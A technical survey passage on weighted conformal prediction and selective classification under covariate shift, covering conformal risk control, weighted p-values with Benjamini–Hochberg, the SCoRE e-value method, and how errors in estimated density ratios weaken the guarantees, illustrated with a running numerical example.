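Weighted conformal prediction weights each labelled score by the normalized density ratio at its input, instead of counting all scores equally. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the 1−α quantile of the weighted scores. Since the new label is unknown, the method assigns the new input's share of the weight to an infinite score, the worst case. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. Normalization cancels any constant factor in the weights, so the method needs the density ratio only up to a constant.

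If the new input's share of the total weight exceeds α, the quantile is infinite and the set contains every label. With α = 10%, this happens to an input of weight 3 when the labelled weights sum to less than 27, and to an input of weight 50 when they sum to less than 450. *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about whole distributions, that the intervals can become uninformative when source and target overlap too little.

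Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They fitted a regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and created a shifted target by resampling the remaining half with known weights. At a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage under shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more across the 5,000 random splits than it did without shift. Unweighted intervals on unshifted data showed almost the same spread when the calibration sample was cut to the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

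The proof also assumes that the target distribution does not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. An operator who uses the calibration results to decide which inputs to send to the system changes the target distribution and loses the guarantee.

### Weighted conformal risk control and marginal risk

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from miscoverage to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious, and gave a version for covariate shift. Let λ be the level of caution, L_i(λ) the loss on labelled example i, and 1 the largest possible loss. For a new input x, the method chooses

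$$\hat\lambda(x)=\inf\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i L_i(\lambda)+w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i+w(x)}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

The fraction estimates the target risk, assuming the new input has the largest possible loss. Each new input gets its own λ because its weight appears in the formula. The expected loss on the new input is then at most α, even if the density ratio is unbounded.

A selective classifier fits this scheme if λ is the confidence threshold and L_i(λ) is 1 when the system answers example i wrongly. Abstaining more often never increases this loss, but the expected loss is the marginal risk. In the running example with 1,000 source questions in exact proportion, the wrong answers at the lenient threshold have a total weight of 78. For an unfamiliar question at that threshold, the fraction is (78 + 3)/1,003, or 8.1%. With a 10% limit, the system answers the question, although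 11.8% of the answers at that threshold are wrong on the target.

Dividing the marginal risk by coverage gives only a loose bound on the chance that an answer is wrong. If the marginal risk is at most 10% and the system answers 66% of inputs, up to 15% of its answers may be wrong. Guarantees for prediction sets have the same weakness. *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Zecchin, Hellström et al., 2025) proves that the loss of a prediction set, such as miscoverage, stays below α on average over all target inputs. If a system answers only when its set contains a single label, most of its misses could still be on the inputs it answers.

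The linear form S(L−α), which turned selective risk into a single mean for the high-probability tests, does not help here because raising the threshold past a correct answer increases that example's loss from −α to 0. For losses that can increase with the threshold, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit. Their repair replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at the current or any stricter threshold. For S(L−α), this changes −α to 0 for every correct answer. Only wrong answers then count, so the average can never fall below 0 as required, and the system always abstains.

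Zecchin and colleagues also studied how shift affects the size of the sets. Their bound depends on the calibration sample size n through n/B², so the number of labels needed grows with the square of the ratio bound B, as it does with Hoeffding's inequality. In an experiment on locating radio transmitters from signals at 137 base stations, they switched some stations off with probability 0.5 in the source and up to 0.9 in the target. With 500 calibration examples, the sets were about the same size at every level of shift. With 100, they grew markedly as the shift increased. No weight exceeded 1.8, so the shift was milder than in the running example.

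### Selecting inputs with weighted p-values

To control the error rate among answers, a method has to account for how many inputs the system answers. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) presents a method that does this for a batch of m target inputs. It aims to select inputs whose unknown outcome exceeds a cutoff, such as molecules that bind to a protein. For each input, the method tests the hypothesis that the outcome does not exceed the cutoff. For a selective classifier, the outcome is whether the classifier is right, the hypothesis is that its answer would be wrong, and rejecting the hypothesis means answering.

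The p-value of input j is the weighted share of labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong with higher confidence than it has on j, where input j's own weight counts as an error. In symbols,

$$p_j=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1\{\text{example } i \text{ is wrong and more confident than } j\}+w_{n+j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i+w_{n+j}} .$$

For any t, the probability that the answer is wrong and p_j ≤ t is at most t. Answering whenever p_j ≤ α therefore limits marginal risk to α, as weighted conformal risk control does.

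The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for limiting false discoveries, adjusts the cutoff to the number of selections. Given m inputs, it finds the largest k such that at least k p-values are at most αk/m, and selects the corresponding inputs. In a batch of 100 target questions, 44 clear the strict threshold, which gives a cutoff of 4.4% at α = 10%. An unfamiliar question right at that threshold has a p-value of 2.8%, so all 44 pass. The lenient threshold admits 66 questions, which raises the cutoff to 6.6%, but an unfamiliar question right at that threshold has a p-value of 8.1%, which is above the cutoff. The procedure therefore accepts only the strict threshold, while the marginal rule accepts both.

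The usual proof for this procedure requires positive dependence, meaning that when one p-value is small, the others tend to be small too. Unweighted conformal p-values have this property because they share the same labelled examples. A small p-value for one input means that those examples contain few confident errors, which lowers the other p-values as well. With unequal weights, a small p-value may instead mean that the labelled examples have small weights, and the other p-values may then be larger. Jin and Candès construct a case in which positive dependence fails, and find that failure is likely when low scores, which here belong to confident errors, tend to have large weights.

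They repair the procedure by giving each input a cutoff that does not depend on its own p-value.

1. For input j, add it to the calibration sample as though its answer were wrong, and recompute the p-values of the other inputs from this enlarged sample.
2. Set input j's own p-value to 0 and run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the batch. Let R_j be the number of inputs it selects.
3. Keep input j if its real p-value is at most αR_j/m.
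4. Since the R_j can differ between inputs, prune the kept inputs. Find the largest r for which at least r kept inputs have R_j ≤ r, and answer those inputs.

Suppose the answer to input j is wrong. If the enlarged calibration sample is fixed as an unordered set, R_j does not depend on which example is the new one, so it can be treated as a constant when the method compares p_j with its cutoff. The chance that p_j passes is then at most αR_j/m. A wrong answer, if selected, adds at most 1/R_j to the error fraction, so each input contributes at most α/m on average, and the batch contributes at most α. With known weights, the expected fraction of wrong answers among the selected inputs is therefore at most α for any sample size and any classifier.

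The pruning rule in step 4 usually selects too few inputs. Multiplying each R_j by a random number between 0 and 1 before pruning preserves the guarantee and yields larger selections, but the result then depends on chance. It is also unclear how much the repair matters in practice. Positive dependence is sufficient but not necessary for the standard procedure, which kept false discoveries below the limit in all of Jin and Candès's experiments. They also prove that, for a bounded density ratio and a fixed batch size, the standard procedure controls false discoveries as the number of labelled examples grows.

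### SCoRE's deployment risks and e-values

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call their method SCoRE, for Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values. It allows any loss between 0 and 1, such as the money wasted on an inactive drug candidate, and avoids the dependence problem. Let ψ_j be 1 if the system answers target input j and 0 if it abstains, and let L_j be the unknown loss on that input. Bai and Jin define two risks:

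$$\mathrm{MDR}=E[L_j\psi_j],\qquad \mathrm{SDR}=E\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_j\psi_j}{\max\left(1,\sum_{j=1}^{m}\psi_j\right)}\right].$$

The marginal deployment risk (MDR) is marginal risk, averaged over the calibration data as well as the new input. The selective deployment risk (SDR) is the average loss per answered input in a batch, or 0 if the system answers nothing in that batch. With 0/1 losses, the SDR is the quantity that Jin and Candès control.

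The method's main tool is a number E_j for each input, with larger values giving stronger evidence that the input's loss is small. In ordinary hypothesis testing, an e-value is a non-negative random variable whose mean is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Bai and Jin adapt this to an unknown loss by requiring E_j ≥ 0 and E[L_jE_j] ≤ 1. E_j can then be large on average only where the loss tends to be small.

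Given such an e-value, the system answers when E_j ≥ 1/α. When it answers, αE_j ≥ 1, and when it abstains, ψ_j = 0, so L_jψ_j ≤ αL_jE_j in both cases. Taking expectations gives an MDR of at most α.

The e-values come from the weighted calibration data. Let s_i be a risk score for example i, where a lower score means a safer input, the reverse of a confidence score. Let W be the total weight of the n labelled examples and the new input. The e-value for controlling MDR is

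$$E_{n+1}=\inf_{\ell\in[0,1]}\frac{W\cdot\mathbf 1\{s_{n+1}\le t(\ell)\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iL_i\mathbf 1\{s_i\le t(\ell)\}+w_{n+1}\,\ell\,\mathbf 1\{s_{n+1}\le t(\ell)\}} .$$

Here ℓ is a guess at the new input's unknown loss. For each guess, t(ℓ) is the highest observed score at which the estimated marginal risk on the target, which is the denominator divided by W, is at most a constant γ. If the new input's score is above t(ℓ), the e-value is 0. Otherwise the ratio is 1 divided by the estimated risk. The method takes the smallest ratio over all guesses.

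To show that the mean of L·E is at most 1, suppose first that the guess equals the true loss. Given the n+1 examples, the threshold and the denominator D are the same whichever example is new. Example i is the new one with probability w_i/W, and in that case L·E equals W·L_i/D if the example is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. When we average over i, W cancels, leaving the sum of w_iL_i over examples below the threshold, divided by D. D is equal to that sum, so the average is exactly 1, or 0 if D is 0. E uses the smallest ratio over all guesses, and the true loss is one of them, so E can only be lower than in this case and the mean of L·E is still at most 1.

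Bai and Jin recommend γ = α. With that choice, the rule has a simple form. The system answers if

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iL_i\mathbf 1\{s_i\le s_{n+1}\}+w_{n+1}}{W}\le\alpha .$$

This rule is the same as weighted conformal risk control with wrong answers as the loss. For 0/1 losses, it is also the same as comparing the weighted conformal p-value with α. The three methods therefore make the same decisions about marginal risk, and the e-values add something new only for selective risk.

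### Controlling the selective deployment risk

For the SDR, each input j in the batch gets an e-value of the same form, with its own weight in W and a different threshold. The threshold is now the highest score t at which an estimate of selective risk stays at or below γ:

$$\mathrm{FR}_j(t;\ell)=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iL_i\mathbf 1\{s_i\le t\}+w_{n+j}\,\ell\,\mathbf 1\{s_{n+j}\le t\}\right)/W_j}{\left(1+\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbf 1\{s_{n+k}\le t\}\right)/m} .$$

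The numerator estimates marginal risk on the target from the weighted labels. The denominator estimates coverage on the target from the unlabelled batch and counts input j as answered regardless of its score. The threshold therefore does not depend on which of the n+1 examples is new, and the argument for MDR also applies here.

The batch decision uses e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It finds the largest number τ such that at least τ e-values reach m/(ατ), and answers those τ inputs. Each answered input has αE_jτ/m ≥ 1, so its loss L_j divided by τ is at most αL_jE_j/m. Summing over the batch and taking expectations gives an SDR of at most α. By linearity of expectation, this bound holds however the e-values depend on each other, so the failure of positive dependence does not affect it.

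In the running example with 1,000 source questions and a batch of 100 target questions, suppose the strict and lenient thresholds are the only candidates. At α = γ = 10%, the estimated selective risk for an unfamiliar question is 6.3% at the strict threshold and 12.2% at the lenient one, so the method uses the strict threshold. The 44 questions that pass it have e-values of about 36 if unfamiliar and 40 if familiar, and the other 56 have e-values of 0. Answering 44 questions requires each to have an e-value of at least 100/(0.1 × 44), or about 22.7, so the system answers all 44.

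Both guarantees hold for any sample size and any score when the weights are known, but only in the limit of large samples and under further conditions when the weights are estimated. Neither requires a ratio bound. A better score increases the number of answers but doesn't change the guarantees. In the unshifted case, Bai and Jin show that if γ is above α, the system eventually answers nothing as the samples grow. They also show that dividing the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1 before e-BH preserves control of the SDR and never shrinks the selection. For 0/1 losses, the method can skip the search over guesses and use ℓ = 1 alone, since L·E is 0 whenever the answer is right.

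### How many labels SCoRE needs and why it needs no uniform bound

SCoRE starts answering with fewer labels than the high-probability tests need. Suppose again that the source sample has exactly the expected proportions, and that the batch contains 100 target questions. Once the system has about 68 labelled examples, it answers the 32 familiar questions above the strict threshold. It needs about 150 to answer the 12 unfamiliar ones as well, because each adds a weight of 3 to its own estimated risk. The high-probability tests needed between 285 and about 1,090 source examples, depending on the test, to certify the same threshold with 95% confidence.

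Part of the saving arises because conformal methods choose the threshold without a Bonferroni correction or a fixed order of testing. The conformal argument uses the new input in the same way as the labelled examples when choosing the threshold, so the choice cannot favour the labelled examples over the new one and needs no correction.

Methods without this symmetry must bound the error at all thresholds at once. For example, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives a bound for shifted data that includes the worst estimation error over the grid, plus a smaller term for the chance that no setting appears safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe such bounds as too loose in practice. Without shift, and for losses without jumps at preset thresholds, their method has an expected loss between α − 2/(n+1) and α, or between 9.8% and 10% for 1,000 examples and a 10% limit. Tibshirani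 and colleagues doubt that a comparable lower bound exists under shift without conditions on the weights, because a single heavily weighted example can move the quantile a long way.

### What an operator who calibrates once can conclude

The remaining saving comes from the weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibrations. It implies little about the one calibration sample an operator has. If the marginal risk averages at most 10% over calibrations, Markov's inequality shows only that at most half of them can produce a risk of 20% or more. To be 95% sure of a marginal risk below 10% by this argument alone, the operator would have to set the limit on the average at 0.5%. In the running example, even the strict threshold has a marginal risk of 2.5%, so the system would abstain.

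In practice, the error rate varies much less between calibrations than Markov's inequality allows, but it often exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled the false negative rate of a system that outlines polyps in medical images, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit. Over 1,000 random splits without shift, the average rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly symmetric, close to half of the splits exceeded 10%. Each split used only 781 test images, so some of this variation is measurement noise. Under shift, a smaller effective sample size widens the spread, as in the airfoil experiment.

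Processing more batches does not average out this variation, because they all use the same calibration sample. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, study the corresponding question for prediction sets, which is how far coverage can fall below its target given the operator's particular data.

### Batches and single answers

The SDR also differs from the error rate among answers, even on average. For a batch of one input it equals the marginal risk, because a refused input counts as zero loss. For a fixed threshold with coverage c and selective risk R, a batch of m independent inputs has

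$$\mathrm{SDR}=R\left(1-(1-c)^m\right),$$

where the second factor is the chance that the system answers at least one input. At the lenient threshold this factor is already above 96% for batches of three. It matters far more when the system rarely answers. A system that answers 1% of inputs and gets 30% of those wrong has an SDR of 2.9% in batches of 10, 19% in batches of 100 and 30% in batches of 1,000. It would meet a 10% limit in the smallest batches although nearly one answer in three is wrong.

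The two rates can also differ when the number of answers varies between batches. Suppose half the batches have two answers, both right, and the other half have 100 answers, 15 of them wrong. The SDR is 7.5%, because every batch counts equally, but 14.7% of all answers are wrong. Bai and Jin note that the SDR approaches the error rate conditional on answering as the batch grows, so an operator can reduce the gap with larger batches. But the system must then wait for the whole batch before it releases any answer, because each decision depends on the scores of the other inputs.

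## What errors in the estimated density ratio do to the guarantee

The tests and e-values described so far assume known weights, but the operator usually has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs in the two domains. If the weights are wrong, the reweighted source sample represents a different input distribution from the target's, and the certificate holds for that distribution.

### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled inputs

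A standard method trains a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Pool the unlabelled inputs, let γ be the fraction that come from the source, and let g(x) be the probability that input x comes from the source. Bayes' theorem gives

$$w(x)=\frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the running example with equal numbers of questions from both domains, an unfamiliar question comes from the source with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%, so its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prefer using a classifier to estimating the densities p and q, because most classification methods accept both continuous and discrete variables without adjustment.

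When the source probability g is small, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. A weight of 50 corresponds to a source probability of about 2%. If the classifier outputs 1%, the weight becomes 99, and if it outputs 4%, the weight becomes 24. A trained classifier also tends to overfit its training inputs, so Park and colleagues use its output only to group inputs and then estimate the weights again on fresh data.

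Kernel mean matching assigns a weight directly to each source input, without using a classifier. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs and implicitly maps each input to a long list of features. The method chooses non-negative weights that bring the weighted average of the source features as close as possible to the average of the target features. Almeida and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel whose width was the median distance between inputs, and allowed no weight above 10,000. To save time, they solved the problem on random samples of 1,000 source inputs and averaged the results. The method gives weights only for the source inputs it processes. These are enough for high-probability tests, but weighted conformal methods also need a weight for each new input.

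The simplest estimator is a histogram, which divides the inputs into K bins and estimates the weight in each bin as its share of target inputs divided by its share of source inputs. With one bin for familiar questions, one for unfamiliar ones and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, the estimated weight of an unfamiliar question has a standard error of about 0.065 when the true weight is 3. Real inputs rarely fall into two obvious bins, and the number of bins needed to keep p and q nearly constant within each one grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Park and colleagues therefore bin inputs by the domain classifier's output, which is a single number, so that inputs in the same bin have similar estimated weights.

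All three estimators rely on assumed structure, whether or not the operator states it. Park and colleagues mention earlier finite-sample results that require smooth densities or a ratio that is a linear combination of kernels.

### How weight errors move the tested mean

Let ŵ be the estimated weights, fixed before the operator sees the labels that the test will use. A threshold is safe if the mean of wS(L−α) over the source is at most 0, but the operator can only test the mean of ŵS(L−α). The difference between the two is

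$$E_P[\hat w\,S(L-\alpha)]-E_P[w\,S(L-\alpha)]=E_P[(\hat w-w)\,S\,(L-\alpha)].$$

Liu and colleagues write the same identity with η(x), the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x, in place of L. The two forms are equal because ŵ, w and S depend only on x.

S = 0 when the system abstains, so a wrong weight on a refused input doesn't affect the tested mean, however large the error. For an answered input, the effect depends on whether its error rate η(x) is above or below the limit α. Giving too much weight to inputs with η below α, or too little to inputs with η above α, lowers the tested mean and makes the threshold look safer than it is. The opposite mistakes make the test conservative.

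Suppose the domain classifier in the running example is too cautious. It gives an unfamiliar question a 40% chance of coming from the source instead of 25%, and a familiar one 53% instead of 67%. The estimated weights are then 1.5 and 0.875 instead of 3 and 0.5. They still average 1 over the source, so checking the average does not reveal the error. With a 10% limit, the lenient threshold gives the following results.

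| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Estimated weight | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Weight error | +0.375 | −1.5 |
| Answered questions, as a share of the source | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Error rate among them, minus the limit | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Effect on the tested mean | −0.0135 | −0.0150 |

The estimated weights lower the tested mean from +0.0120 to −0.0165, so the threshold passes once the operator has enough labels. These weights imply a target with 70% familiar and 30% unfamiliar questions. On that mixture the system would answer 78% of questions and get 6.15% of all questions wrong, a selective risk of 7.9%. The selective risk on the true target is 11.8%.

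An operator who knows the weights are uncertain could require the tested mean to stay below zero by a safety margin. If only the sizes of the weight errors are known, the margin has to cover the worst case. The mean absolute weight error over answered inputs is 0.72 × 0.375 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.42, and |L−α| is at most 0.9, so the margin must be 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.378, about thirteen times the actual shift in the mean.

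The factor of thirteen comes entirely from not knowing where the classifier makes its mistakes. None of it comes from the two weight errors cancelling, because both push the mean down. The worst case assumes that |η−α| is 0.9 on every answered input, as if the classifier were always wrong on the inputs with too little weight. The actual values are 0.05 for familiar questions and 0.10 for unfamiliar ones, which give 0.27 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0285, exactly the shift.

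A margin of that size would also rule out safe thresholds. At the strict threshold, the same weights give a tested mean of −0.0336, which is too close to zero to pass with the worst-case margin of 0.27. Even with unlimited source labels, the strict threshold would pass only if the weight errors were about thirteen times smaller. For example, the estimated weight for unfamiliar questions would have to rise from 1.5 to about 2.89.

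### Two checks on estimated weights

The operator can catch some bad weights without any target labels. If the weights are right, the weighted share of source inputs that clear a threshold equals the share of target inputs that clear it. In the example, the weighted share at the lenient threshold is 78%, but only 66% of the unlabelled target inputs clear it. The weights are therefore wrong, but this comparison doesn't reveal how the error rate is affected.

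The operator could also divide the estimated 6.15% of wrong answers by the observed coverage of 66%. This gives a selective risk of 9.3%, which is closer to the truth than 7.9% but still under the limit. Bai and Jin's method for selective deployment risk also estimates coverage from the unlabelled batch, so wrong weights affect only the numerator of its risk estimate.

Another check is whether the weights average 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant does not change the sign of E_P[wS(L−α)], so a test based on this quantity tolerates a common scaling error. The loss L' in Theorem 9 of Almeida and colleagues is sensitive to such errors because it gives abstained inputs the value αw and relies on the weights averaging 1. At the lenient threshold, the mean of L' is 0.112 with the true weights, above the limit of 0.1. If all estimated weights are 11% too low, the mean drops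 below 0.1 and the unsafe threshold passes. This can happen in practice because the constraint that Almeida and colleagues put on kernel mean matching lets the average weight lie almost anywhere between 0 and 2 when the source sample is large. Dividing the weights by their average removes the scaling error.

### Clipping and unbounded ratios

Some density ratios have no upper bound. Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and with mean 0 in the source domain and 1 in the target domain. The density ratio is then e^(x−1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. The mean squared weight is only 2.72, so the average loss of precision is modest, but rejection sampling and the betting test have no finite bound B to use.

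Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. With a cap of 5 in this example, the mean squared weight drops from 2.72 to 1.91, so the estimates become more precise. But the weights now average 0.954, so the calculation omits 4.6% of the target distribution. The omitted part comes from inputs that make up 13% of the target but under 2% of the source.

Clipping only lowers weights, so by the error identity it makes a threshold look too safe when the system answers the clipped inputs and gets more than α of them wrong. With a 10% limit, the tested mean is then too low by at most 0.9 × 0.046 ≈ 0.041. If the system answers the clipped inputs and gets less than α of them wrong, clipping makes the test conservative. If it abstains on them, clipping changes nothing. Clipping is therefore safest when the confidence score is low on inputs that are rare in the source.

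In the example with two kinds of question, the lenient threshold passes once the cap on unfamiliar questions is below 1.8. With the loss L', it passes at a cap of 2, because clipping also lowers the average weight.

Capping the estimated ratios at or above the true maximum does no harm, because the cap can only move an estimate closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues clip their estimates at a known ratio bound for this reason. An operator who does not know the bound may clip weights unintentionally in rejection sampling, where an example with weight w is kept with probability w/B. That probability cannot exceed 1, so a weight above B counts as B. Almeida and colleagues set B to the largest estimated weight, which can be too small if the estimator smooths the ratio or if the source sample contains none of the inputs with the largest weights.

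The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues for unknown ratios both require the ratio to be bounded. Some recent work estimates the target average without a general-purpose estimate of the ratio. Liu and colleagues cite Adil and Błasiok (2026), who recover the target mean of an unknown bounded function from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, under structural conditions on the distributions. A risk certificate requires both such a mean and a confidence bound on it.

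### Weights computed on a reduced representation

Estimating a density ratio over raw images or text is infeasible, so operators first reduce each input to a short vector h(x). Almeida and colleagues used the model's class scores as h(x) in their image experiment. The density ratio of h(X) between the domains is much easier to estimate, but it can replace the true ratio only under extra conditions.

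Their condition is that the label and the input are independent given h(X). Then p(y|h) is the same in both domains. If the prediction and the decision to answer also depend only on h(x), as they do when h(x) contains all the class scores, reweighting by the ratio of h(X) gives the correct selective risk. The vector of true class probabilities satisfies this condition, but a model's scores are only estimates of these probabilities. Two images with identical scores can therefore have different chances of error, which happens when a model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

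A reduced representation h(x) is also safe when the true weight w(x) depends on x only through h(x), because the weights computed from h are then the true weights, however the labels are distributed. In the fraud data of Almeida and colleagues, the credit-risk score alone determines the chance that a record enters each domain, so weights based on that score would be exact.

When both conditions fail, unlimited unlabelled data do not help. Suppose the representation in the running example is a detector that labels questions as familiar or unfamiliar. It is right 80% of the time for each kind, independently of whether the system answers or errs. Questions labelled unfamiliar make up 32% of the source and 56% of the target, so they get a weight of 0.56/0.32 = 1.75. The others get 0.44/0.68 = 0.65. Questions that really are unfamiliar then have an average weight of 1.53 and familiar ones 0.87,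 close to the 1.5 and 0.875 above, and the estimated selective risk at the lenient threshold is 8.0%. The weights exactly reproduce the target distribution of the detector's output.

The coverage check would still reveal the error in these weights, because the confidence score is not part of the representation. If the operator adds the score to h, the weighted source automatically matches the target's coverage at every threshold. The remaining error comes from questions with equal scores but different error rates, and no check on unlabelled data can detect it.

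### A bound based on the total weight error

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bounded how much set validity a weighted conformal method loses when its weights are wrong. If the estimated weights average 1, the chance that the set contains the true label is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,E_P\left[\,|\hat w(X)-w(X)|\,\right].$$

Reweighting the source with ŵ gives the input distribution with density ŵ(x)p(x), so the prediction set is valid for a new input from that distribution. The probability of any event under that distribution differs from its probability under the target by at most half the mean absolute weight error, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

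In the running example the bound is ½(0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 0.30, because the estimates put 30% of the target's mass on the wrong kind of question. A set with a nominal validity of 90% would therefore be guaranteed only 60%. The same bound applies to the marginal risk, which is the probability that the system answers wrongly. This risk is estimated at 6.15%, but it could be as high as 36.15%. Dividing by the observed coverage of 66% gives a selective risk of up to 55%, while the true selective risk is 11.8%.

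The bound holds however the operator estimated the ratio, but computing the bound requires the true weights. It therefore serves mainly to show that the guarantee degrades smoothly and returns to its nominal level as the weights improve. Almeida and colleagues use the same kind of distance when p(y|x) itself changes. Correct weights then control the risk on a hybrid distribution, which pairs target inputs with labels drawn from the source p(y|x). The true target risk can exceed the limit by at most the total variation distance between this hybrid and the real target distribution.

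### Weight intervals and the worst-case choice

Park and colleagues replace each estimated weight with an interval that contains the true weight with high probability. Their intervals come from a histogram with K bins. For each bin, they compute Clopper–Pearson lower and upper bounds on its source share, p_lo and p_hi, and on its target share, q_lo and q_hi. The weight of every input in the bin then satisfies

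$$\frac{\max(0,\;q_{lo}-E)}{p_{hi}+E}\;\le\; w(x)\;\le\;\frac{q_{hi}+E}{\max(0,\;p_{lo}-E)} .$$

The smoothness constant E limits how much the two densities may vary within a bin. If a bin contains too few source inputs, the denominator on the right is 0 and the bin's upper end is infinite. The ratio bound B is the largest upper end over all bins.

The threshold then has to be safe for every combination of weights within the intervals. It is enough to check the worst combination, which gives each error the upper end of its interval and each success the lower end. This is the worst case because a larger weight makes an example more likely to survive rejection sampling, and a surviving error raises the Clopper–Pearson bound while a surviving success lowers it.

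Park and colleagues proved this for prediction sets, where an error is a missed label. It carries over to selective risk because wS(L−α) increases with the weight w when an accepted answer is wrong and decreases with w when it is right. The operator assigns part of the failure probability δ, written δ_w, to the intervals and the rest to the risk test. Park and colleagues split δ evenly between the two. Since the intervals hold for all inputs at once, the operator counts δ_w only once, however many thresholds the test covers.

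With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ_w = 0.025 and E = 0, the density-ratio intervals in the running example are about 2.8 to 3.2 for unfamiliar questions and 0.48 to 0.52 for familiar ones. The worst case within these intervals raises the tested mean at the strict threshold from −0.0192 to −0.0161. By the normal approximation, with a total δ of 0.05, the operator needs about 640 labelled source examples instead of 285. Halving δ for the risk test raises the number to about 400, and the intervals account for the rest of the increase.

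A worst-case bound that uses only the sizes of the weight errors, up to 0.2 and 0.02, would require a margin of 0.0187, which is almost the whole distance to zero. The interval method loses only 0.0031 because it uses each example's actual label, and most answers are right.

The worst-case choice of weights is still more pessimistic than necessary when the true weight is constant in each bin. A wrong answer to one familiar question and a right answer to another must then have the same weight, but the worst-case choice gives them 0.52 and 0.48. Choosing a single worst weight for each bin would reduce the loss to about 0.0008. Park and colleagues point out another unused constraint, that the true weights average 1, but imposing it would make the exact worst case hard to compute.

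The assumptions are hard to satisfy. Increasing K, the number of bins, makes the densities more nearly constant within each bin but leaves fewer inputs in it, so the intervals widen. Park and colleagues used 10 bins, following common practice in calibration, and set E to 0.001 rather than computing it, which would have required estimating densities in their network's 2,048-dimensional feature space. Even with unlimited data, E = 0.001 leaves an interval of 0.98 to 1.02 for a bin that holds 10% of each domain. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to choose K and E.

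Almeida and colleagues criticise the method because its guarantee depends on two constants that an operator has no rule for setting. They add that the smoothness assumption fits poorly with data that mix categories and numbers, such as bank records. They instead use kernel mean matching and assume that its weights are accurate. This avoids the constants but gives up any formal allowance for error in the weights.

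### Correcting the estimate with a model of the errors

Qiu and colleagues use the source labels a second time, to learn which inputs the classifier gets wrong. In their setting the error is a missed label in a prediction set. The same construction for selective risk starts with a model η̂(x) that predicts the probability of a wrong answer on input x. One could ignore the weights and average S(η̂−α) over the unlabelled target inputs, but the result would inherit every mistake in the model. The corrected estimate adds a weighted average of the model's mistakes on labelled source data:

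$$\underbrace{E_Q[S(\hat\eta-\alpha)]}_{\text{unlabelled target}}+\underbrace{E_P[\hat w\,S\,(L-\hat\eta)]}_{\text{labelled source}} .$$

To find the error of this estimate, write the target average as a source average with the true weights. The terms that contain α then cancel, and the difference from the true mean is

$$E_P[(\hat w-w)\,S\,(\eta-\hat\eta)].$$

This is the earlier error identity with η̂ in place of α. Plain weighting corresponds to an error model that predicts an error rate of α for every input. With a better model, the same weight error has a smaller effect. If either the weights or the error model is exactly right, the difference is zero, a property called double robustness.

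Suppose the model predicts error rates of 6% for familiar and 16% for unfamiliar questions that the system answers at the lenient threshold, but the true rates are 5% and 20%. With the weights 0.875 and 1.5, the error in the corrected mean is 0.27 × (−0.01) − 0.15 × 0.04 = −0.0087. The corrected mean is therefore 0.0120 − 0.0087 = +0.0033, and the unsafe threshold now fails the test, as it should. If the model instead predicts the source average of 6.8% for every answered question, regardless of familiarity, the error is −0.0247 and the unsafe threshold still passes.

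The method fits the density ratio and the error model on some folds of the data, evaluates the estimate on the remaining fold, and then rotates the folds so that overfitting does not bias the estimate. It also requires the density ratio to be bounded. Its upper confidence bound relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Qiu and colleagues deliberately gave up a finite-sample guarantee after proving that prediction sets with such a guarantee are uninformative when the covariate shift is completely unknown.

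According to Qiu and colleagues, the shortfall in confidence is typically at most of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors. If both errors shrink as n^(−1/2), as they do for simple parametric models, this bound shrinks as n^(−1/4). If both shrink as n^(−1/3), which is more realistic for flexible models, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/12). Ignoring a constant factor, that is 0.46 for 10,000 examples and 0.32 for a million. If both shrink as n^(−1/4), the bound does not shrink at all. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the bound gives an operator little assurance at ordinary sample sizes.

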